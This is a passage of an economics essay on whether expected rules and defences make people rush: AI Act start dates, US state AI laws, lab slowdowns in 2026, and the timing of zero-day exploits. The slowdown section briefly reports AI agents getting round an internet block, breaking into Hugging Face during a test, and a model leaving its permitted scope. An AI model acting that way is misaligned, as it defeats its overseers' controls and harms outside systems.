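The evidence for this is only anecdotal. In Texas, requests for power from large users, most of them data centres, rose from about 60 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to more than 220 a year later. In June 2025 the state passed a law that charges large applicants at least $100,000 for a connection study and makes them disclose duplicate requests, and its regulators then spent months writing the detailed rules. The rise could reflect a rush to file before those rules took effect, but it could also reflect an ordinary boom in AI investment, or companies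 asking for power at several sites when they meant to build at one.

Ohio's experience suggests that many such requests are not serious. The utility AEP Ohio stopped accepting new data centres in March 2023. In 2025 the state's regulators approved terms that make new data centres pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserve, even if they use less. Requests then fell from about 30 gigawatts to 13. A wave of applications before a moratorium could therefore lead to much less building than its size suggests. A proper test would compare monthly filings in counties debating a moratorium with filings in similar counties that were not, and count how many early applicants started building.

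## AI laws with start dates and proposals to slow frontier development

A property developer who applies to build on a site before a moratorium hopes the old rules will still apply to the project. AI companies can hope for the same when a law treats products differently depending on when they reached the market, as the European Union's AI Act does in several places.

The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its bans on a few practices started in February 2025, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models, the kind that run chatbots, started on 2 August 2025. The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Euronews' *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027* (2025) gives the examples of software that analyses CVs, evaluates school exams or assesses loan applications. Most of the duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, but lawmakers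 postponed them six days before that date.

### Two extra years for early models

A company that makes a general-purpose model must document how it trained the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk", and the company must also test it for dangers, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. For models that reached the market before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027 to comply. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model is on the market from the day it first becomes available in the EU, whether by download, through a cloud service or inside an app.

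A lab with a model nearly ready in July 2025 could therefore gain two years to comply by hurrying its release. That covers most of a model's useful life, since the median top model keeps first place for only about seven weeks. Labs got the two years without hurrying for models already on sale, such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-3, which Dataconomy's *The EU's sweeping AI law is about to take full effect* (2025) listed in the systemic-risk class.

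Releasing a model before the date saved a lab less than it might seem. A lab that releases several models a year needs the tests and paperwork for its next model anyway, so it only avoids doing them for one model. The Commission also could not fine anyone under these rules until 2 August 2026. (The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.) And the Commission promised that in the first year it would treat companies that had signed its code of practice, an agreed way of complying, as acting in good faith even if they fell short.

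### One sale before the date

The Act is more lenient towards high-risk systems. If a system is on the market before the rules start, they don't apply to it until the company significantly changes its design. Only systems meant for public authorities must comply by a fixed date, 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed the start of these rules by 12 or 16 months. Lawmakers said the delay was needed because the technical standards companies need to show compliance, and the national authorities that would check it, were behind schedule. They also settled that, under the exemption, a company that has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before the start date may keep selling identical units without meeting the new requirements.

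| EU rule | Start date | What a product gains by being on the market earlier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Two years, until 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content | 2 August 2026 | Four months, until 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent, or of children | 2 December 2026 | Nothing |
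| High-risk systems that stand alone, as in hiring or education | 2 December 2027 (was 2 August 2026) | Exemption until the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems inside regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2028 (was 2 August 2027) | Exemption until the design changes significantly |

Under the one-unit rule, a company that sells hiring software needs only one customer by 1 December 2027 to beat the deadline. Beating the 2007 engine standard cost American haulage companies much more, because they had to buy every truck they wanted before it took effect.

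To keep the exemption, though, the company has to leave the design alone, and AI products improve quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that complying would cost €500,000 and that selling an outdated product loses the company €20,000 a month to better rivals. After 25 months, the losses would equal the savings. For a company that would have redesigned its product within a year, the exemption mostly postpones the cost of complying. The exemption is worth much more for software that hardly changes.

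Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green in the European Parliament, calls the exemption "a loophole". He told Soares (2026, *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*) that it gives companies a reason to launch the riskiest systems early, because those carry the most obligations. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, expects companies to rush systems to market before late 2027. Both opposed the delay, and neither offered data, which could not exist yet because the date was so far off.

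Even if they are right, the race may matter less than the postponement itself. Suppose companies launch ten high-risk systems a month (also an invented figure). Moving the date by 16 months exempts 160 systems that would have had to comply under the old timetable, even if no company speeds up its launches. Bringing forward three months' worth of launches would exempt another 30.

### American state laws

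New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, these developers will have to publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and issue transparency reports on their models. A similar law in Illinois starts at the same time and also requires independent audits from 2028. California's law has been in force since January 2026 and allows 15 days to report an incident.

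These laws give a lab much less reason to hurry. Most of the duties apply to the company, not to individual models, so a lab that releases a model in December still has to publish its framework in January. An early release would presumably not exempt it from the Illinois audits either. The big labs already do much of this in California. New York mainly adds a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and its maximum fine for a first violation, $1 million, is under 0.2 percent of the revenue of any company the law covers.

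### Looking for a rush in the data

If companies had hurried to beat the EU's 2025 date, we would expect more releases in July and fewer in August. But GPT-5, that summer's best-known release, came out on 7 August 2025, five days too late for the two-year grace period. OpenAI had also released two models that anyone could download on 5 August, the same day Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1. The labs may have thought the grace period was worth little, or they may have aimed for July and missed.

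Labs release too few models for a count of releases to settle whether they rush before a law's start date. Suppose the leading labs together release 20 important models a year, or about 1.7 a month. By chance alone, about 3 percent of months would have five or more releases, and months with four would be too common to be evidence of a rush. A researcher would therefore need to see at least five releases in the month before the date, three times the usual number, to call it a rush. If a rush doubled the usual rate, the count would reach five only about one time in four. The truck study could detect its bulge because companies buy thousands of trucks a month.

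There are far more small models, and Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, hosts over three million. Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold (2026), in *Studying AI Act Mentions*, searched its documentation pages, discussions and change records up to September 2026 for references to the Act. They found 3,332 candidates in nearly 80 million records. They read them all and discarded more than half, many of which were about Arosi, a language whose code is "aia". That left fewer than 1,600, or about one record in 50,000. Most of the mentions on documentation pages are claims that a model complies or that the user is responsible for complying, and some developers write that the Act does not apply to them.

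So most of these developers have not visibly reacted to the law. But a developer who published a model in July 2025 to escape the rules would have had no reason to say so, and Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted mentions, not release dates. The site records when users created each repository, so someone could check whether uploads of models large enough to fall under the Act jumped before 2 August 2025, compared with uploads of smaller models.

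Early training is harder to observe because labs rarely announce when a run begins. Under the EU's rules, a lab gains nothing by starting early unless it also releases early. Companies must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass the 10^25 threshold, but the Commission does not publish those notices as a series that outsiders could study.

Of the three, spending is the easiest to observe but the hardest to interpret. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 percent more than the year before, according to a Financial Times count after the first quarter. The increase fits better with companies that expect high demand and light rules, because a company that expected severe limits on AI ought to build fewer data centres, though it might also bring spending forward to finish them before a rule took effect.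 A fall in spending after a rule took effect would be better evidence that companies had rushed, but no rule yet in force is strict enough to cause such a fall.

### Staying away, or moving the date

A company can also respond to a rule by keeping its product out of the market. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release its upcoming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, and blamed unpredictable European regulation. Its licence for Llama 3.2 that autumn excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. The dispute was mostly about data protection law and Meta's wish to train on Europeans' posts, and the AI Act's rules for such models were still a year away. Meta later refused to sign the code of practice, but the code is voluntary, and refusing to sign it did not in itself keep a model out of the EU.

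In June 2026 the US Commerce Department put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which cut off foreign users, and lifted the controls within weeks. The controls arrived by letter, so Anthropic had no start date to beat. According to Zhao's Chinese news report *白宫加速制定AI模型发布标准，前沿模型发布受限将成常态？*, Washington also had OpenAI limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted groups.

Asking for more time can be easier than hurrying or leaving. In the spring of 2025 many people expected the EU to "stop the clock" on the Act. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who later became its lead negotiator on the Omnibus, told Duball (2025), in *Navigate 2025*, that a pause looked likely, partly because of American pressure and partly because the code of practice, due on 2 May, was late. The Commission approved the code only on 1 August, according to Baker McKenzie's *General-purpose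 AI obligations* (2025), but the rules for general-purpose models still took effect the next day. A lab that had counted on a pause would have seen no reason to hurry, which is another possible explanation for GPT-5's release date.

The pause applied to high-risk systems instead. Campaigners regard it as a victory for lobbyists. EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), from a network of European digital rights groups, concludes that the outcome weakens the Act and encourages industry to try to reopen other laws. Soares cites a count by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl that found 69 percent of Commission meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16 percent with NGOs. The count shows which groups had access to the Commission, but not whether they caused the delay. The agreed standards for complying with the rules were missing, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines,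 Introduces New Rules*, a law firm's summary, also notes, so the rules would have been very hard to enforce. Member states had complained as well as companies.

The delay may also make companies take the next deadline less seriously. A company that hurried a product out by July 2026 to beat the old deadline spent money for nothing, because products its rivals launch up to December 2027 are now exempt too. Companies that remember this would be less tempted to rush, but they would also have less reason to prepare.

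### The slowdown of 2026

While Europe was postponing its rules, several American labs began asking for a slower pace, and some slowed down themselves. In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, Siegler (2026) wrote in August that the race looked "sort of paused". He compared it to a motor race under a caution flag, but noted that there was no formal agreement to slow down. The White House was planning to vet the most capable models before wide release, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had proposed a standards body to test them.

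On 12 September Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay calling for slower AI development. He wanted outside evaluators inside the labs and an exemption from competition law so that rival labs could coordinate on safety. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down*, points out that much of this became law in Europe in August 2025, which Amodei does not mention. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed with the essay. Cheng (2026), in *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, called this a rare moment of agreement among the major labs but noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

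Governments then took milder steps. In late September, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios. A few days later, six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. President Trump had said that same week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

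The labs' own pauses went further than anything governments asked for:

| When | What the lab did |
| --- | --- |
| August | OpenAI paused some of its training by trial and reward for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August |
| August | Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks |
| September | OpenAI halted further training of its most capable models with access to outside tools, after an agent got round a block on internet access |
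| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its permitted scope in tests |
| November | Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next main model until at least January |

These moves are the opposite of a rush. The November delay pushed a large training run past 1 January 2027, when the New York and Illinois laws start. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026), Anthropic postponed the run by at least six weeks, moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 other employees. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, also attributes the delay to safety and security concerns. Nobody seems to have reported a lab speeding up in the last three months of 2026 to get ahead of a rule. Anthropic's releases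 also did not become more frequent as January approached. Fable 5 came out in June, Fable 5.1 at the start of September and Fable 5.2 by late November, roughly one every three months.

The events of 2026 don't show that AI developers are immune to the green paradox, because developers faced hardly any limits that would give them a reason to speed up. The accord cannot bind them, the talks with China have produced no limit on training, and the state laws mostly require documents.

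The pauses also have causes unrelated to expected rules. In July, a group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, and OpenAI's later pauses followed this and other security failures. Amodei says that no incident caused Anthropic's delay and that the company wanted better safeguards first. Anthropic also listed its shares on 19 November, after raising $81.3 billion, and announced the delay eleven days later. A newly listed company may want to look careful, or may want rules that would also burden its rivals. All of these motives can be present at once, and the timing alone doesn't show which ones were.

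A leading company has a further reason to favour a slowdown, because a freeze would keep it ahead. Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in late November, the highest of any public model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On that reading, Amodei was asking for a freeze at a convenient time. But he also held back Anthropic's next model before any rival had to do the same. This does set Anthropic back, though by less than it seems, because its smaller research runs continue and will recover some of the lost time.

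The usual argument against waiting is that Chinese labs would catch up. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not copy American models' outputs and methods. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs have less to copy, so they would probably slow down too, though by less. An American lab would then lose less of its lead by waiting than it fears, which would weaken one reason to rush before a pause. However, those estimates describe the recent past, and a long pause would give Chinese labs time to learn to do without American models.

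On 30 November, the day Anthropic announced its delay, the leaders of both companies called for stricter rules and pointed to their own pauses (Grande, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules*). Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Amodei set out principles for a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks before each new training run and each release. No such law exists. If Congress passed one with a future start date and exempted runs already under way, labs would have a reason to begin training early, which the European and state laws have never given them.

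## Expected defences: using an attack before it is blocked

Unlike a lab that starts training early to escape a law with a known date, a spy agency that has found a secret flaw in Microsoft's software can't look up when it will lose the use of that flaw. If Microsoft learns of the flaw, it will release a patch, an update that removes it. The flaw will then lose nearly all its value, because the agency can't use it to get into any computer that has installed the patch. An expected patch therefore lowers the future value of a stored flaw much as an expected clean substitute lowers the future price of oil, but the drop is far larger.

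Governments store such flaws. Google Threat Intelligence Group, which tracks hackers, calls a flaw a zero-day if attackers used it before a patch was publicly available.

### When to use a secret flaw

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, model the choice between using a flaw now and saving it for a better occasion. Each year the holder learns how much is at stake with his target, as if by rolling a die on which a 1 is a quiet year and a 6 might be a war. He knows the odds but not the future stakes.

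Two probabilities describe the flaw. Persistence, *P*, is the chance that it will still work next year if he leaves it alone. Stealth, *S*, is the chance that it will still work next year if he uses it. He also counts a gain next year as worth only 0.9 of the same gain today, and this factor is *w*. His policy is a threshold: he uses the flaw in any year when the stakes reach it. If *q* is the yearly chance of that happening and *G* is the average stake in the years when he attacks, the flaw is worth

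V = q × G ÷ (1 − wP + q × w × (P − S))

Suppose nobody else will ever find the flaw, so P is 1, and each use has a 50% chance of revealing it. If the attacker attacks only when the stake is 4 or higher, he attacks in half of all years, at an average stake of 5, and the flaw is worth 2.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.225), or 7.7. Attacking every year gives only 6.4, and no other threshold gives more than 7.7, so he does best to wait for a stake of at least 4.

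If persistence falls to 0.4 and stealth to 0.2, keeping the old threshold yields 2.5 ÷ 0.73, or 3.4, while attacking regardless of the stakes yields 3.5 ÷ 0.82, or 4.3. The attacker therefore uses the flaw at once, even when the stakes are lowest.

The formula implies that an attacker loses w × (P − S) × V in future value by attacking, so he attacks whenever the stakes exceed this loss.

| Persistence | Stealth | Future value lost by attacking | Lowest stakes at which he attacks | Chance of attack in a year |
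| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.1 | 3 | 67% |
| 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 100% |

Low persistence makes the holder of a flaw discount the future more heavily, as the risk of a coup does for a sheikh in Sinn's model. A sheikh with a 3 percent yearly risk of losing his oil field adds 3 points to his discount rate. The holder of a flaw multiplies next year's value by w × P, where P is persistence. This is equivalent to a discount rate of 11 percent when P is 1 and 178 percent when P is 0.4.

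A coup transfers the oil to somebody else, while a patch makes the flaw useless to everyone who knew of it, which is good for the public. The oil market also slows a rush to sell, because early sales lower the price until waiting is profitable again. Attackers face no similar restraint. If several of them know the same flaw, each attack makes it more likely that someone will notice the flaw, which gives the others a reason to hurry.

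Axelrod and Iliev conclude that more effort spent on finding flaws makes each stored flaw less persistent, so its holder uses it sooner. Better detection of intruders, once in place, lowers stealth, so the holder waits for higher stakes. With persistence at 0.8, the holder attacks at any stakes if stealth is 0.7, but waits until the stakes reach 3 if stealth is 0.4.

How much a holder hurries also depends on what he is waiting for. A criminal who steals credit card numbers earns about the same in any year, so the model has him use a flaw immediately and for as long as it works, which leaves him no stored flaws to use sooner. Mass attackers don't seem to hurry to adopt new flaws either. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, which examined two million attack signatures, found that they update their tools slowly and pick easy targets. Governments do have reasons to store flaws, but a crisis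 may matter many times more to them than an ordinary year, so they may keep waiting even when they expect a defence. If the six stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, a holder with persistence of 1 waits for 16 or more. When persistence drops to 0.4, he attacks at 4 or more, so he still holds back in a third of all years.

The model has had little testing. Axelrod and Iliev apply it to past cases such as Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet relied on four zero-days at once, so they infer that its persistence was low and that its makers were right to use it quickly. But they had to guess the persistence, and a critic on a University of Kent blog objected that the model requires users to guess probabilities and measure things that nobody can measure. Countries also don't always follow the model. Axelrod and Iliev think China acted too early in 2010 when it cut off exports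 of rare-earth metals to Japan over a detained fishing captain. China could have kept that threat for years, and after it carried out the threat, other countries began to invest in their own mines.

### Microsoft Exchange, March 2021

Exchange is software that companies and governments use to run their own email. Vumetric's *At Least 10 Threat Actors Targeting Recent Microsoft Exchange Vulnerabilities* (2021) reports that on 2 March 2021 Microsoft released patches for four flaws that attackers were already using. The attacks had begun quietly. Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* reports that the security company FireEye saw three groups of intrusions from January onwards. *Mitigate Microsoft Exchange Server Vulnerabilities* (2021), from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, told server owners to look for signs of a break-in going back to at least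 1 January.

Another security company, ESET, noticed on 28 February that a group called Tick was using the flaws, and three more groups soon did the same. The day after the patch came out, many more began breaking into servers in bulk. ESET's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021) describes these attacks and counts more than ten groups and over 5,000 affected servers by 11 March. Threatpost reported that a volunteer who had helped to warn the owners of some 46,000 servers wrote on 9 March that the number of vulnerable servers was falling while the number of compromised ones was still rising.

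ESET's dates show that several groups had details of the flaws before Microsoft published anything. The attacks in the days before the patch look like the green paradox, because groups that knew a patch was coming would have had a strong reason to attack that weekend. But the dates don't show whether the groups had been saving the flaws. They may have just obtained them from a leak or a common seller and started immediately.

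The larger surge came after the patch. Most of those attackers learned of the flaws only from Microsoft's announcement, and they hurried because more owners were installing the update every day. Publishing a defence can therefore set off a rush even among people who had no attack in reserve, because it reveals what the defence protects against.

Broader counts suggest that attackers now exploit flaws earlier than they used to. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI shrinks zero-day exploit time from a year to a single day* (2026), data from the Zero Day Clock, a website that compiles public records, show that attackers used 73.2 percent of exploited flaws before official disclosure, up from 31 percent five years ago. The security company VulnCheck found a much smaller change, in figures that appear on GovEvents. Nearly 29 percent of the 884 flaws it newly listed as exploited in 2025 had been attacked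 on or before the day of publication, up from 23.6 percent.

The Zero Day Clock's trend is probably exaggerated. Attackers have had five years to exploit a flaw from 2021, and the late attacks pull that year's figures down. A flaw from this summer can be in the data only if someone exploited it quickly. Neither count shows how long attackers had known about a flaw, so neither distinguishes an attacker using up a stockpile from one using a flaw found last week.

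### Flaws that AI finds first

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos had found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to companies that could patch them. Within about a month, Anthropic and some 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*.

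Anyone with a store of flaws now had public notice that patches were coming. *Will intelligence agencies and hackers be incentivized to burn their stockpiled 0-days*, a forum post written soon afterwards, asked whether holders would use their flaws before they stopped working. The post, written by someone who claims no great expertise in security, also listed reasons for doubt. AI may not find the same flaws that governments have stored, it may still be worth saving flaws for a crisis, and holders who expected the patches may have already acted. The skewed stakes in the model support the second reason.

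The post's other reason seems to me to support the opposite conclusion. According to the post, holders who expect AI to find them new flaws may value their present ones less, which reduces the urgency of using them. But in Axelrod and Iliev's model, an attacker holds back because of the value he loses by attacking. If he can replace a flaw easily, he loses little, so he attacks at lower stakes. The result would be a lasting increase in attacks rather than a rush that ends when the patches arrive.

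Persistence seems to be falling. Axelrod and Iliev cited evidence that other people rediscovered only 3 to 5 percent of flaws in two popular browsers within three years. But in April 2026 a researcher who reported a flaw in an online shop learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks, according to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*. Another researcher agreed with the makers of Linux systems to keep a flaw secret for five days, but outsiders who had found it themselves published it within hours. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents could find a flaw from a rough rumour of what it was about.

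These are all flaws that AI finds easily. Flaws in government stockpiles have already survived years of searching, and may survive longer. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Anthropic Mythos* (2026), asserts without giving evidence that some of what Mythos found was the work of national intelligence services.

If holders were emptying their stores, zero-day attacks should have increased after April. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) has the most useful figures, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) gives the monthly averages:

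| Flaws that attackers used, per month | 2025 | January to August 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Flaws with a patch already out (the difference) | 2.5 | 7 |

Most of the growth came from flaws that already had a patch. Google's researchers suggest that attackers are using AI to study patches and announcements, which would make the Exchange pattern more common. An AI agent found a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group was using the flaw within four days of its disclosure, and five more within seven, according to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026).

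Zero-days rose too, and August stands out with 22. The previous seven months must have averaged a little over nine, so there was no surge in the spring and early summer. August could be the start of a rush, but it is one month, and the numbers are small enough for a single campaign or batch of patches to move them. Attackers used only about one in 431 of the flaws disclosed in 2026. The count also includes only the zero-days that somebody discovers. If defenders search much harder, they will find more attacks that were already under way, and the count will rise even if attackers have changed nothing.

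Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam considered the opposite worry, that attackers are using AI to find many zero-days and keeping them secret. In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), he said this was less likely than AI not yet being good enough to find many important ones.

In one clear case, the stock of flaws shrank before attackers acted. In 2025 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a flaw that attackers knew about but had not yet turned into a weapon, and the patch came out before their campaign began, according to IBM's *The front of the cyber kill chain just moved*. Such cases can reduce the total number of attacks. Suppose governments hold 100 flaws (an invented number), each for a different target and with a persistence of 1. By the first row of the table above, they would use about 50 in the coming year. If they learn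 that persistence will drop to 0.4, they use all 100. But if AI tools get 60 of the flaws patched before the holders can react, at most 40 remain to be used, fewer than the 50 or so that governments would have used without AI.

Holders' third choice is to report a flaw to the company that can fix it. The United States has a formal process for deciding which flaws to keep, and Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that the process should change because of the wave of flaws discovered by AI. A government loses little by giving up a flaw that will probably be worthless in a year.

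Attackers can also refill their stores of unused attacks. In May 2026, Google reported in *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* the first zero-day attack tool that it believed someone had developed with AI. The attacker planned to use the tool widely, and Google thinks that finding it first may have prevented this. In October, flaws in the web language PHP leaked before they were patched. Someone tried to use them on 17 October, four days before the official patch according to The Costa Rica News' *AI Cuts the Time to Detect and Exploit Digital Vulnerabilities*, though *The Exploit Was the Bottleneck* (Ezra and Zhang, 2026) puts the gap at 12 hours. The flaws had been in the code for over ten years, but nothing suggests that anyone had been saving them.

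Francis deSouza, who runs Google's cloud security business, expects AI to eventually make software harder to attack, but calls the transition a "critical window of risk" (deSouza 2026, *Defending Your Enterprise When AI Models Can Find Vulnerabilities Faster Than Ever*). That would be a weak green paradox without a strong one. The counts up to August are consistent with this, but most of the extra attacks came after patches, not in anticipation of them.

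### A lab that expects better safeguards

Developers are in a different position from oil owners and attackers. Suppose a lab expects better safeguards next year, such as filters that reliably stop misuse or patches for the software its model could attack. Its unreleased model will keep its value when they arrive, and may gain value, because the lab can sell it with less risk. This isn't the green paradox, because the safeguards give the lab no reason to rush its release, but their expected date can still affect when it releases.

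Suppose, hypothetically, that releasing a model now wins a lab customers worth $100 million who would otherwise go to a rival for good, and that misuse costs the lab $20 million a month until safeguards arrive. Releasing now pays if the safeguards are less than five months away. A lab that would wait if it expected them in a year therefore releases now if it expects them in three months.

In the opposite case, releasing earns $20 million a month, and releasing without safeguards does $100 million of damage all at once, perhaps because criminals find many flaws in the first week. Each month of waiting costs $20 million, so the lab waits if the safeguards are less than five months away and releases now if they are further off. An expected safeguard therefore delays a lab in cases like this, but hurries it when the gain comes once and the harm builds up.

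Project Glasswing is the best evidence for waiting. Anthropic had no plans to release Mythos widely until the most important software was much better defended, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Mythos #2*. It gave the model to large technology companies and over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software, with $100 million in free credits. This fits the second example, because nobody can undo an attack. Waiting was also fairly cheap, since Anthropic planned to charge these partners once the credits ran out.

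It is less certain how much the wait improved safety. The founder of Intruder, a security company, argues in TechRadar that restricting Mythos is not a practical safeguard, because models that anyone can use also find new flaws. He sells protection against such attacks, but his company did find a new flaw with one of those models. Attackers with stored flaws could also learn from the announcement that patches were coming, so some may have acted sooner while the developer waited.

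Nobody seems to have documented a lab releasing a model early because it was counting on a future safeguard. Such a lab would have little reason to say so, and its release would look to outsiders like any other launch with weak safeguards.

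## How the timing of a rule can prevent a rush

A government can schedule a rule, unlike the discovery of a software flaw. It also chooses what the rule covers and how much warning people get. Each of these choices can prevent a rush, for example by leaving people no time to act early or by removing the exemption that makes acting early worthwhile.

### Starting at once

In the two-period market, a tax of 15 that began in period two brought six units of oil forward, while a tax of 10 in both periods held two units back. Taxing oil from the start removes the untaxed period that owners hurry to use. The tax must also grow no faster than the owners' discount rate, or they will sell earlier.

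Van der Ploeg and Withagen show that a carbon tax equal to the harm done by an extra tonne of carbon dioxide always rises more slowly than the discount rate, so it causes neither the weak nor the strong paradox. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an extra tonne will do $2 of harm next year and 2 percent more in each later year, and that society discounts the future at 4 percent. The total harm is worth 2 ÷ (0.04 − 0.02) = $100 today, so the tax should be $100 now and $102 next year. It grows more slowly than the discount rate because each year's harm drops out of the sum once it has passed: 100 × 1.04 − 2 = 102.

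Sinn doubts that anyone could calculate this tax, since carbon builds up in the air and the yearly harm follows no simple pattern. He prefers a constant tax per tonne, but thinks no government could credibly promise to keep it constant.

Carbon taxes tend to start low and rise. British Columbia announced one in February 2008 and began charging it that July, which left little time for a rush beforehand. It then raised the rate from 10 to 30 Canadian dollars a tonne by 2012, an increase of about 32 percent a year. The province burns too little fuel to affect world extraction, but a worldwide tax that rose as quickly would have given fuel owners a reason to sell in 2008 what they had planned to sell in 2012.

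A strict policy that starts at once is also expensive. *Climate Policy and the Energy Transition* (Sarkis, 2026) simulated an economy that has to replace fossil equipment with renewable equipment, and compared ways of cutting emissions by about 52 percent. In the immediate versions, a carbon price, a tax on fossil energy and a subsidy for renewables jump to their final levels on the first day. In the gradual versions, they start near zero and rise while emissions exceed the target, achieving nine tenths of the cut in 35 to 40 years.

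| Policy | Welfare loss if immediate | Welfare loss if gradual |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cap on companies and households | 3.5% | 1.3% |
| Cap on companies only | 5.7% | 0.6% |
| Carbon price alone | 5.9% | Not simulated |

(The losses are measured as a share of consumption, compared with no climate policy.)

Sarkis finds "at most" a small green paradox under the gradual path, even though a path that starts near zero and that everyone knows will rise should set one off. A lasting fall in extraction soon outweighs any early increase. Owners in this model have to keep exploring to replace what they extract, and they cut exploration sharply when future sales look less profitable.

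This is some reassurance about gradual rules, but the model assumes that everyone knows and believes the whole future path of the policy. The comparison also favours the gradual policies, because all the policies end at the same yearly emissions and the slower ones release more carbon on the way. Sarkis attributes the savings to the time that gradual rules give for old equipment to wear out and be replaced. But when he made new equipment almost free to install, the loss under the gradual cap on everyone fell only from 1.26 to 1.20 percent, so much of the saving probably comes from postponing the sacrifice.

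### Making early sales less attractive

Sinn suggested several other remedies in 2008 and acknowledged their drawbacks. One is a tax that starts high and falls. In the two-period market, a 25 percent tax on owners' income in period one that lapsed in period two would cut early sales from 60 units to 53. But a tax that kept falling would eventually become a subsidy for oil, unless the government set a floor. Voters who worried more about the climate each year would also be unlikely to let the tax fall.

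Sinn has more confidence in taxing the interest that owners earn on the money from their oil. In the two-period market, that money earns 50 percent between the periods. If governments took a fifth of the interest, owners would earn 40 percent and sell 58.3 units early instead of 60. To cancel the rush caused by the expected tax of 15, governments would have to take three quarters of the interest. A tax on interest slows extraction at any level, whereas a carbon tax can speed it up if the government misjudges how fast the rate should rise. Tax havens are the obstacle, so Sinn wants a minimum tax wherever interest is earned.

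Sinn would also like owners to feel safer. In the two-period market, removing a one-in-four risk of a coup lowers early sales from 66.7 units to 60. He concludes that, for the climate alone, it might have been better to support Saddam Hussein and other dictators who had oil than to threaten them with democracy, though he adds that other considerations mattered. The evidence that coups speed up extraction is too mixed to justify such a policy, even for someone who cared only about emissions.

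Sinn's main proposal is a worldwide cap on emissions with tradable permits, which the publisher's summary of his 2012 book calls a "Super-Kyoto" system. If the cap limits sales from the start, fuel owners can't sell more early, whatever they expect later. Nearly all the countries that buy fuel would have to join. In 2004 the countries with binding Kyoto limits produced 29 percent of the world's carbon dioxide, and adding the United States, China, India and Australia would have raised that to about three quarters. Sinn admits that a world body deciding how much fuel people may burn would be a form of central planning, with all its faults. He also says that the world must act before owners have time to react. That is hard to do through a treaty, because negotiations over a cap on this scale could take years, and owners could sell more in the meantime.

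### Buying deposits and leaving them alone

Sinn considered paying owners a yearly fee for the fuel they leave underground, but thought no one could persuade countries already suffering from expensive oil to pay its owners to make it scarcer. Harstad (2012), in *Buy Coal! A Case for Supply-Side Environmental Policy*, proposed the cheaper option of buying only the deposits that are barely worth extracting.

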